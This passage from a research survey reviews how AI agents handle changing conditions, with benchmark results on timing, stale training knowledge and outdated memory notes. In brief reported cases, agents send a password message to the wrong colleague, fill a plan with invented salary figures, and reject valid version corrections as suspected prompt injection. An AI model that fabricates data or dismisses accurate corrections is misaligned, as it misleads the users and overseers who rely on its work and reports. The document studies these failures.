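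Lilienthal and Hong had more success when they fused two tools into one, so that the software performs the check and the action without returning to the model in between. In a simulated messaging workspace with GPT-4o, this reduced the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. But the model can no longer use the result of the check to decide whether to act, so a programmer has to write that decision into the tool in advance, such as "book if the total is at most €118". The programmer also has to know which pairs of tools to fuse. An automatic detector based on tool descriptions found only 25% of the risky sequences in the reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

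A conditional write eliminates the gap between checking a fact and acting on it, for the facts it covers. The agent asks the hotel's system to book Hotel A only if the total is at most €118 and cancellation is free, and the system checks both conditions at the moment it commits the room. If either fails, the system makes no booking and returns the reason. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar feature for browsers, which would perform a click only if the relevant part of the page had not changed since the agent saw it.

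Conditional writes work only with services that support them, and the agent has to state every condition that matters. If it leaves out free cancellation, the booking will go through even if the hotel no longer offers it. Conditions can also be too strict. An agent that insists on a price of exactly €118 would turn down the same room at €115.

Where the service allows it, the agent can instead reserve first and decide afterwards. It could hold Hotel A's last room for fifteen minutes, read the cancellation terms, and then pay for the room or release it. This gives a slow model time to reason, but other customers can't book the room during the hold, and the hold can expire before the model finishes reasoning. An agent that crashes or fails to release its holds may needlessly block several rooms.

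Jiang and colleagues also suggest checking the result after each action. This adds an observation and a model call to each step, and the checking model can make mistakes too. A check after the action would catch the wrong hotel while free cancellation still applied, but it would come too late for an irreversible payment.

Most of these remedies cause a wrong action to be rejected instead of carried out. In the Lisbon run, the booking tool had already rejected a booking for a room that was no longer available, but the agent still failed because it did not move on to Hotel B.

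### A test in which the clock keeps running

Most tests of agents pause the simulated world while the model generates a response. Froger and colleagues designed Gaia2 so that the clock keeps running and other events can happen before a slow model answers. The test imitates a smartphone with twelve apps, such as email, a calendar, shopping and taxi booking, which together offer 101 tools. Its 1,120 scenarios contain events that the designers scheduled in advance. *SCLATE* (2026), which describes another platform for running these scenarios, explains that an event can be triggered by a time or by a state of the world. For example, a friend may reply a set time after the agent sends a message.

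The scaffold adds new notifications to the model's context just before each call to the model. If an event occurs while the model is writing, the model sees the notification only at the next step, after the scaffold has executed the action the model was choosing. By default, the scaffold passes on only high-priority notifications, so a setting outside the model determines which events the model is notified about.

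Three groups of scenarios are directly relevant to changing environments. In the Adaptability group, new information changes what the agent should do. One task is to arrange a property viewing with a friend and update the calendar if she replies with a different property or time. The Time group has deadlines and waiting periods. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and orders one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. According to *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the skill involved includes deciding when to act and when to wait for a notification. The Noise group adds random tool failures, changes to how tools must be called, and irrelevant events such as spam email.

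An automatic checker compares each action that changes something, and the timing of that action, with a human-written solution. It does not check how the agent gathered information. Its results matched human judgments on 98% of 450 runs. Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times per model. For comparison, the table also includes the Execution group, which requires long series of actions in the right order. The last three rows come from Yang and colleagues, who tested newer models, but not on the Noise group.

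| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 20.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 55.0% | 4.4% | – |
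| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 45.9% | 2.1% | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.2% | 56.9% | 1.2% | – |

More reasoning improved GPT-5's scores on everything in the table except Time, where its score fell from 5.2% to zero. Froger and colleagues then reran the Time scenarios with the simulated clock paused while the model wrote. GPT-5's score with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 had therefore failed about a third of the scenarios only because it was slow. It failed the rest even with the clock paused, so faster models would solve only part of the problem. A few scenarios also require several actions at almost the same moment, which a scaffold that makes one call at a time can't do.

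Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should think briefly about routine steps and at length only about difficult ones. The delay between checking a fact and using it is another reason to do this. An agent could do its slow reasoning before it needs up-to-date facts, then check and act quickly.

Newer models have improved on Adaptability, where GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both exceed 50%, but they still fail nearly all Time scenarios. Time scores depend on the provider's servers and the reasoning effort as well as the model, so scores from different research teams are only roughly comparable. Yang and colleagues report an overall score of 56.4% for GPT-5.5, averaged over five groups of scenarios. GPT-5 scored 48.2% over the same five groups, so the gain is about 8 points. Froger and colleagues report a lower overall score for GPT-5, 42.1%, but it averages seven groups and isn't directly comparable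 with the 56.4%. Yang and colleagues did not test any GPT-6 model.

Two runs with the same schedule of events can still meet different conditions. *SCLATE* compared its platform with the original on 50 scenarios and found that events arrived in the same order and within two seconds of their scheduled time. But the agent's progress by that time can vary. When a friend's message arrives after 60 seconds, the agent might already have made the booking in a fast run but not in a slow one.

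### Carrying on with the old plan

Agents sometimes see evidence of a change but act as if nothing had happened. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a common case of this, in which an action has no effect. They recorded agents working in a simulated software company and on simulated websites, picked steps where an action should have changed the screen, and replaced the next screen with a copy of the previous one. They then gave a model the whole history up to that point and asked it to choose the next action.

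In one case, an agent had to tell two colleagues, Mike and Mark, that their passwords were invalid. After it wrote to Mike, it clicked to open its conversation with Mark. The click failed, and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent assumed that it had switched and sent Mark's password information to Mike.

A second model scored each response, giving the lowest score when the agent continued as if the failed action had worked. The table shows the share of cases with that score at temperature zero.

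| Model | Acted as if the step had worked |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% |

Other agents noticed the problem and still handled it badly. One could not reach a colleague to ask about salaries, so it filled a project plan with invented figures. Another failed to send a file and told the user to send it by hand, although it could have tried again. The best responses said what had failed and repeated the click or tried another method.

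These rates do not measure how often agents make such mistakes in everyday work, because Zhang and colleagues chose moments when a mistake was likely and would matter. The judge matched human labels in only about 76% of 160 sampled cases, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The result is still useful because the agents already had all the information they needed. Checking again before the next action would only have shown them the same unchanged screen.

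Newer models have a related difficulty resuming interrupted work. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) gave models control of one to three simulated robots that sort, deliver and clean. Each of the 99 tasks has an undisturbed version and one or more changed versions, in which the user revises the instructions, actions fail at random, or an urgent job interrupts the current one. In undisturbed tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded about 74% of the time, whether it controlled one robot or several. When jobs were interrupted, it made no errors in reassigning the robots, but it finished only 12 of the 21 suspended jobs that it should have resumed.

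Bernat and colleagues measure robustness as the share of tasks solved in the undisturbed version that a model also solves in the changed version. This measure mixes the effect of the change with ordinary variation between runs. An agent with a 0.75 probability of solving each task, changed or not, would repeat only three-quarters of its successes, so the changes would seem to have harmed it. Repeated runs of the undisturbed version would show how much of the loss occurs without any change.

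### Late and outdated messages from other agents

Changes can also come from inside a team of agents. A main agent often gives parts of a task to subagents, which work at the same time and report back when they finish. The main agent does not control when the reports arrive or what has changed by then. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software repair. One subagent reports that the tests pass. Another then cleans up the code, which makes that report unreliable, but the main agent gets no message to run the tests again.

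Zeng and colleagues tested nine models on 200 tasks, three times in each of two conditions. The main agent received its subagents' reports either one by one while it continued to work, or all together after every subagent had finished. Average success was 26.0% with separate reports and 29.7% with batched reports. The differences were small, between 1.0 and 6.0 points, but every model did better with batched reports. If the timing had no effect and the models' results were independent, all nine would agree in direction about once in 256 experiments. The models shared the same tasks and software, so chance agreement is more likely than that.

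Some agents finished too early. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held half of the plans, and the shutdown cancelled the subagent before it could deliver them. The same model passed when it received all the reports at once.

The researchers also scored how well each agent handled one particular report, from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent reached the correct outcome, made the necessary changes, left valid work alone, avoided forbidden actions and ran the right checks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45.1. A program that followed the ideal response scored between 96 and 99, so the tasks were solvable.

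Agents did worst in situations that called for little or no change. They averaged 8.6 when a report arrived twice and they should have ignored the copy, and 12.2 when one subagent failed and the main agent had to redo that part without changing the rest. They averaged 57.5 when a report widened the scope of the work. The comparison is imperfect because different situations used different tasks, and a run scored zero if the agent finished before the report reached it.

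Zeng and colleagues tested a simple remedy with three models, making the agent rethink its plan whenever a report came in. Scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, while the number of model calls grew by 7.5% to 10.2%. Replanning helps when the old plan is out of date, but an agent can replan without knowing which of its finished work is still valid.

### Training on tasks that change

Agents may handle change badly because many training environments are static. A model trained in one never learns that a free hotel room can become unavailable. Yang and colleagues built DynaWeave to turn static tasks into changing ones automatically. A language model proposes events that would affect a given task, and the software triggers them after a specific action, at a set simulated time, or at random with a fixed seed. In the hotel task, for example, another customer might reserve the room just after the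 agent confirms that it is free.

An event can change what counts as success, so the software also has to adjust the scoring. It revises only the requirements that the event affects, and only if the event happens. Before accepting a new scenario, it runs the solution to the static task, which must now fail, and a solution that accounts for the event, which must pass. The new scoring must also match the old when events are switched off. Each task therefore has a static and a changing version, and comparing versions like these can help diagnose a failure by showing whether it persists when the environment is frozen.

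Yang and colleagues produced 2,095 changing tasks in 36 environments, with 3,414 events in total. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved the tasks, and the researchers trained three smaller Qwen3.5 models to imitate its trajectory on each one. They then tested the small models on Gaia2, ToolMaze and CostBench. CostBench is a travel-planning test in which prices, preferences and available tools change during the task. The ToolMaze figures are the share of tasks completed when a fault was present, averaged over the four kinds of fault.

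| Model | CostBench, before and after | ToolMaze with faults, before and after | Gaia2 Adaptability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 3.0% → 70.3% | 12.1% → 22.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 72.4% → 90.8% | 21.3% → 25.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| 9 billion parameters | 86.8% → 92.4% | 26.4% → 28.3% | 0.0% → 2.1% |

Much of the jump from 3% to 70% may come from learning to use tools correctly rather than learning to handle change. Before training, 19.8% of the smallest model's tool calls on CostBench were invalid, and afterwards 0.2% were. The model might also have learned this from static tasks. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on the static versions for comparison, so we can't tell how much each kind of learning contributed.

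A further experiment gives some evidence that the kinds of change a model is trained on matter. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,048 trajectories and left out one source of change at a time. When trained with all three sources, the model completed 87.1% of CostBench tasks. Without changes to the user's request, it completed only 50.4%, less than before training. Leaving out changes to resources and tools lowered the CostBench score less, but it caused the largest drop on ToolMaze, where success with faults fell from 24.1% to 19.1%. These differences fit the tests, since users' preferences change in CostBench and tools fail in ToolMaze.

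Scores on ToolMaze remain low. After training, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 66% of tasks when there was no fault and 28% when there was one. Its composite score, which also counts recovery, was 32.28, compared with 32.19 for the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. That difference is too small to mean much, and neither model copes well. On lasting faults with corrupted output, training raised the smaller model's score only from 10.0% to 10.3%. It also scored just 1.0% on Gaia2's Time scenarios. Yang and colleagues suggest that their training tasks lacked these types of change, in which the agent has to recognise without an error message that its information is wrong, or decide for itself when to check again.

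## How does outdated training knowledge lead to wrong or inconsistent actions?

The Lisbon agent booked Hotel C because it relied on a cancellation rule that the chain had since dropped. A model can learn many facts that later become outdated, and its published training cutoff is only a rough guide to which ones.

### Why a model's knowledge has no single date

Developers pretrain a model on a very large collection of web text, often followed by a smaller collection of selected texts, and then fine-tune it on example conversations and tasks. Each collection can end at a different date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects two models from OLMo 2, a family with public training data. They gave the models openings such as "In 2015 there" and looked for the first year for which present and future verbs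 were more probable than past ones. In the smaller model, that year was 2021 after the first stage of pretraining and 2023 after the second.

Training data also include little about the last months before a cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. OLMo 2's pretraining data run to the end of 2023, but the most frequent year in phrases such as "In 2015" was 2008 in the first training stage and 2010 in the second.

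Old statements can therefore outnumber new ones. Suppose 1,000 pages in the training data describe free cancellation at Hotel C's chain, and 20 pages from the last two months describe the new rule. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the new rule a probability of only 2%, although its training data included the change. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of this type. When asked who coaches the football club PSG in 2026, Llama 2 named Tuchel, who had left the job before the model's cutoff of September 2022.

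### How researchers measure a cutoff

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) located models' knowledge cutoffs by asking questions that nobody could have answered before a news event, such as when Adan Canto died. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, and the researchers kept 1,713, or about seven per week. They told each tested model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it agreed with the correct one.

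An algorithm then divided the scores, in order of date, into periods in which the average stayed about the same. A penalty for each extra division kept it from treating every bad week as a boundary. A date at which the average drops is a possible cutoff. Some models had one such date and others had two or three.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
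| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its cutoff is clearly unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years before the one OpenAI published.

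Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several drops may correspond to several stages of training, but their results have other possible explanations. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 before its first drop to 0.93 after it, while the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If refusals scored zero, the questions it did answer averaged about 1.75 in both periods. In that case, its answers were equally good, and it declined more often because it either knew fewer of the later events or was more cautious about them.

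The date of the drop is also suspicious because at least eleven models from nine companies had one in the second half of February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same two weeks. The later questions may be harder, or the models may share a source of web text that covers later events less well.

### The same error in every run

A false belief stored in the weights is the same in every run, so the error it causes is bias rather than variance. If the model gives nearly all of its probability to the old cancellation rule, neither sampling nor rounding will often change the answer.

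*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer self-consistent if the model gives it with greedy decoding and repeats it, possibly reworded, in all 15 random samples. Passing this test is strong evidence that an error is stable, but not proof. A model that gives some other answer 18% of the time would still produce 15 matching samples about one time in twenty.

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether signs of uncertainty reveal outdated facts. They asked six models 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, and used dated records to find which facts had changed since each model's cutoff. They scored several methods by the chance of ranking a changed fact above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ scored 0.54 on average, and methods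 based on the model's token probabilities did no better.

When a fact had changed, the models didn't always give the old answer consistently. Sometimes they gave a name that matched nobody in the records. The six models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that disagreement between runs is a poor sign of outdated knowledge.

### When a fixed belief looks like chance

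An outdated belief causes inconsistent behaviour if the agent relies on it in only some runs. Suppose the Lisbon agent opens Hotel C's terms in 60% of runs and then avoids the hotel. In the other 40% it relies on recall, which is always wrong. If $c$ is the chance of checking, the failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure}) = c \cdot f_{\text{check}} + (1-c) \cdot f_{\text{recall}} = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4,$$

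where each $f$ is the failure rate for that kind of run.

The results alone, six successes in ten runs and a consistency score of 0.04, would look the same if the agent had been undecided between two hotels. But the agent's belief was the same in every run, and sampling determined only whether the agent used it. The trajectories show this, because every run with a lookup succeeds and every run without one fails. Real runs won't divide so neatly, and runs with a lookup may differ in other ways too, so giving the agent the current rule is a better test.

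Under greedy decoding, every run would instead make the more probable choice. With a 60% chance of checking, every run would check and succeed, but if a small change to the prompt lowered that chance to 40%, every run would fail. With sampling, testing only a few runs can also hide the problem, since at a 60% chance of checking, there is a 22% chance that three runs all check.

The wording of a request can also affect whether the agent looks up current information. A user may prompt a lookup by mentioning today's date or writing that the chain has new terms. An agent's records can also look as if it had become worse when only the world has changed. For example, an agent that books Hotel C in every run is right until the chain changes its rule and wrong from then on.

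### Old versions of software

Software offers the best measurements of outdated knowledge because public registries list every version of a package and its release date. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents 60 short programming requests, ten for each of six software ecosystems. The requests never mentioned a package, so the agents chose which packages and versions to use. Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in the OpenCode scaffold, attempted each request three times.

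The researchers counted a version as stale if the agent's choice excluded the latest release as of 2 October 2026. They left out runs in which the agent didn't add the package at all. Opus chose a stale version in 42 of 146 runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%), with large differences between ecosystems:

| Ecosystem | How the agents mostly chose versions | Opus 5.5, stale runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stale runs |
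|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | Memory | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | Lookup or memory | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | Package manager | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | Package manager | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | Package manager | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | Package manager | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

By default, a package manager fetches the latest release of a package from a registry. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects, has no command that does this, and both agents wrote its version numbers from memory. For example, they wrote version 4 for a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1. The ecosystems differ in other ways, but the Cargo results also suggest that memory was the cause. The Cargo runs with outdated versions were those in which the agent typed a version number instead of using the package manager.

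Repeating the tasks hardly changed the totals. Opus chose 14 stale versions in each of the three rounds. The count would typically have varied by about three if every run had had the same independent 29% chance of choosing a stale version. DeepSeek chose the same old version of JUnit, a Java testing library, in all three runs of one task.

The Maven runs are closest to the hotel example, where the agent checked some facts and recalled others. Opus consulted the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14, mostly for a single package while it filled in the others from memory. A lookup didn't always help. Twice, DeepSeek queried a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found the latest version of a database connector, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

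The agents chose some old versions deliberately and for good reasons. Both chose an old release of a Go package because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. In most runs of another task, they chose an old version of Kotlin because the project had to work with Java 7. An old version number therefore doesn't prove that the agent had an outdated belief. An investigator has to check whether the agent knew of a newer release and whether it had a reason to avoid it.

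### Shared habits and known vulnerabilities

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested which library versions models choose when they have no tools and must rely on recall. They gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from the website Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside every library they used. The models tended to choose the same few old releases. Across all ten, 43% of the version numbers for the numerical library NumPy were 1.24.3, and 73% of those for a popular web library were 3.14.0.

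The median release date of the versions each model chose was 9 to 31 months before that model's cutoff. Both ends of that range are uncertain because they come from models whose cutoffs Wang and colleagues obtained by asking the model. For GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, the gap was about 16 months. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, in which a version that is several years old appears in far more documents than a recent one.

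Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks included at least one library version with a publicly listed vulnerability. For each model, at least 72% of the vulnerabilities were public before its training cutoff, so newer training data alone would not have prevented most of the exposure. These figures don't measure how often ordinary projects are at risk, because the researchers used only libraries with at least one listed vulnerability. They also filled in the latest release wherever a model gave no version. The vulnerable version that appeared most often, Django 6.0.1, is too new for most of the models to have learned, so it probably came from this step.

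The same study shows that library versions that work under one version of Python can fail under a later one. Wang and colleagues ran code from a second set of tasks under several versions of Python. With the library versions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had chosen, 90.8% of the programs installed and passed an automatic check under Python 3.10, but only 34.2% did under Python 3.12. Python's developers had removed a component that many old packages need for installation.

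Such a break can come long after the agent's knowledge has become outdated. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) followed 830 functions, methods and classes that developers had marked for replacement. In 68.6% of cases, the old call still worked after the announcement. By August 2025, however, 753 of the 830 had lost their original definition, their working call or both. An agent that uses an old call may therefore succeed for several releases and then fail every time, even though the agent has not changed.

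### Errors about the current date

A model can also be wrong about the date. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, and its replies denied that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Its replies accused Karpathy of trickery, and its answer changed only after it got access to live information.

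A model can keep assuming the wrong year even when nobody argues with it about the date. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes using Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning described the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". This may do little harm in editing, but an agent that assumes the wrong year could search for hotel rooms on a night that has already passed, or dismiss a page with the current terms as fake.

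Scaffolds commonly put the date in the model's instructions. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how much this affects models by telling them that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. They asked for the year and separately tested which verb tense the model used with different years. A small OLMo 2 model, trained to expect such an instruction, gave the right year 94.6% of the time. Its verbs matched that year only 1.7% of the time and continued to fit a year near the end of its training data. The newer Qwen3.5 27B always gave the right year, but its verbs matched only 53.3% of the time.

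The experiment tested verb tenses rather than actions, and most of its years are far from any date that a real agent would see. It still shows that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the model will treat the rest of its knowledge as dated. Stating the date also doesn't tell an agent what has changed. It gives the Lisbon agent a reason to check Hotel C's terms, but the agent has to open them to learn what they now say.

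### Supplying current facts

Wang and colleagues compared a general warning with specific information. In one condition they told the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. In another they listed a safe version of each library, or the least vulnerable one if no safe version existed. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

| Model | No help | Warning | List of versions |
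|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |

The warning had almost no effect, because a model that doesn't know which versions are safe can't follow it. The list helped a lot, although the models also added libraries that weren't on it. On a separate set of programming tasks with tests, listing the versions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 18.2% to 52.2%. Adding excerpts from the matching documentation raised that rate only to 52.4%, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 45.9% to 41.9%. The software selected those excerpts by comparing them with the question, so they may not have covered the functions the model used.

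Even correct information in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave six models questions about events after their cutoffs, each with a short passage that contained the answer. The models answered correctly in 71.6% to 86.9% of cases. When the passage supported a false answer, they gave that answer in 71.6% to 94.1% of cases. A search therefore helps only if it finds a current source. An old travel blog could mislead the Lisbon agent about Hotel C just as its training data did.

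Telling a model to check a passage can make its answers less accurate. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that told models to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from it or decline to answer. On events before its cutoff, GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, nearly always because it declined to answer. With false passages, it adopted the false answer in 74.8% of cases, up from 42.7%. The check may not be the only cause, because in a further comparison on newer events, the instruction to rely on the passage made models adopt more false answers even without a check.

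A scaffold can enforce a version lookup instead of asking the agent to do one. Sharma and colleagues built a program that checks each package version against the registry before the agent can save it. If the version is stale, the program blocks the change and gives the latest release. In a new set of runs, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 cases where it had first chosen a stale version, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. The program would also block an old version chosen for good reason, so a project that needs one must have a way to allow exceptions.

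DeepSeek sometimes rejected the correction because it was newer than anything in its training data. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, its reasoning described the message as a possible prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. In one run it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist". Opus never expressed this suspicion. Sharma and colleagues note that Claude Code labels these messages and tells the model to treat them as coming from the user, while OpenCode returned them as an unexplained tool error. Because both the model and the scaffold differed, the label may not fully explain the difference in behavior. Removing the suspicion entirely would be dangerous because real attacks take the same form, but an agent can check the correction against the official registry, as DeepSeek did in some runs.

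Looking up every fact would make an agent slow and expensive, so developers also need a way to choose which facts to check. Elbadry and colleagues tried a simple rule based on how often a fact has changed in the past. It estimates the chance that the model's answer is out of date with the same formula as for the check-to-use gap, $1 - e^{-\lambda g}$, where $\lambda$ is the average number of changes per year and $g$ is the number of years between the model's cutoff and the date of the question. If a post changes hands every four years on average, that chance is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%, two years after the cutoff.

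When the researchers could check only 20% of the questions, this rule found 49% of the outdated answers. Using the model's uncertainty about its first token instead found 45%. A classifier trained to recognise changed facts from the model's internal activations found 63%, but customers of a hosted model don't have access to those activations. The rule needs only a record of past changes. A developer could use the rule to make an agent always look up prices and cancellation terms but rely on memory for the location of Lisbon.

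## How do stale memories and wrong predictions mislead an agent?

An agent can also be wrong about things that were never in its training data. Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions, and a note that was true when the agent wrote it can become false. Agents also predict what their actions will do, and sometimes carry on as if a failed action had worked.

Suppose the Lisbon user once told the agent that they always drive and need a hotel with parking, and the agent saved this as a note. Months later, the user mentions selling the car while asking about something else, but the agent doesn't update the note. If Hotel A has no car park, the agent may reject it in every run and book a more expensive hotel with parking the user no longer needs.

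### How a note becomes false

After a session, the scaffold or a language model selects facts worth keeping and stores them with a date. When a new request arrives, the scaffold searches the store for similar entries and adds the best matches to the text the model reads. These entries become part of the history $h_t$, along with the request and the tool results.

No step in this process checks whether a note is still true. A search for hotels will probably find the parking note, because it mentions hotels, but miss the message about the car, which doesn't.

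Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. Let $m_o$ be an old message that supports a value $v_o(a)$ for some attribute $a$ of the user, such as how they travel. A later message $m_n$ creates an implicit conflict if, together with common knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, it rules out the old value,

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a),$$

and no message since $m_o$ has explicitly corrected that value.

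Sometimes both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In other cases, a change in one attribute makes another out of date. The move to Portland also makes the user's old commute obsolete, and a broken leg rules out cycling to work for a while, even if the user never mentions the commute. The sale of the car is another example.

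### Recognising a change without acting on it

Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios with such conflicts. Half involve a single attribute, and half involve a change in one attribute that affects another. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The old and new messages appear in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, among sessions on unrelated subjects.

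Each scenario comes with three questions, 1,200 in total. In the cycling scenario, the first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second contains a false premise, asking for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an open request for this week's commute plan and doesn't mention the bicycle or the injury. The table shows the share of responses that took the change into account, averaged over both types of conflict. LightMem is a memory system, used here with GPT-4o-mini.

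| System | Direct question | False premise | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Qwen3.5 27B recognised that a memory was outdated in 59% of cases when asked about it, but took the change into account in only 31% of open requests. Every model in the table did worst when the question assumed that the old situation still held. Changes that spread to another attribute were also harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 64% on conflicts about a single attribute and 46% on conflicts that spread to another.

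Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who lives in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The expected answer is that the user has moved away, but they could be on holiday. Every scenario also contains a change, so the test doesn't measure how often a system discards a memory that is still true.

For direct questions, LightMem's search found the new message 77.5% of the time, but 56.1% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The old memory ranked first in 88.2% of searches and the new one in 5.2%. LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when it stored the new message. It found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those memories for an update.

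The wording of a request affected which memory ranked first in a search. For open requests, the old memory ranked first in only 25.5% of searches. An agent whose stored notes haven't changed may therefore act on an outdated note when a request is phrased one way but not another, which could look like random variation.

Memory can also make repeated runs differ, because an agent that writes a note at the end of each run starts the next one with a different history. An operator who wants to repeat a task under identical conditions has to restore the memory to its earlier state first.

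### An old fact beside the new one

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an old fact does harm when the new one is also visible. They used a public test with a long list of numbered statements, in which later statements replace earlier ones. For example, an early statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one gives Thomas Kyd, so Kyd counts as correct.

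For each of 74 questions, the researchers gave the model the newest statement of a fact and three unrelated statements. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3. All 50 errors repeated the obsolete fact. The researchers had told the models that higher numbers replace lower ones and had set the temperature to zero.

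Retrieving more text made the problem worse. When the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%. The retrieved text always included the newest statement, and even at the lower limit it included both versions of each disputed fact, so the additional statements seem to have made it harder to choose between them.

These results may overstate the problem for personal notes. Many of the obsolete statements in the test, including the one that Beaumarchais wrote the play, are true in the real world, so the model's training favoured the old answer. The training data contains nothing about whether the Lisbon user owns a car, so it would not favour an outdated note about that.

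Deleting old versions works well on this kind of list. *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy for a system that withdraws outdated memories and 58.3% for one that keeps everything. A simple rule that keeps only the latest value for each fact also scored 89.0%. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) compares agents' scores on the test with those of a similar rule. It argues that whether a low score reveals a missing ability depends on the questions and how they are scored.

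Such a rule works only if the agent can match two statements to the same fact. It would replace the stored author of a play with a new one, but "I sold my car" wouldn't overwrite "needs parking" unless something connected them.

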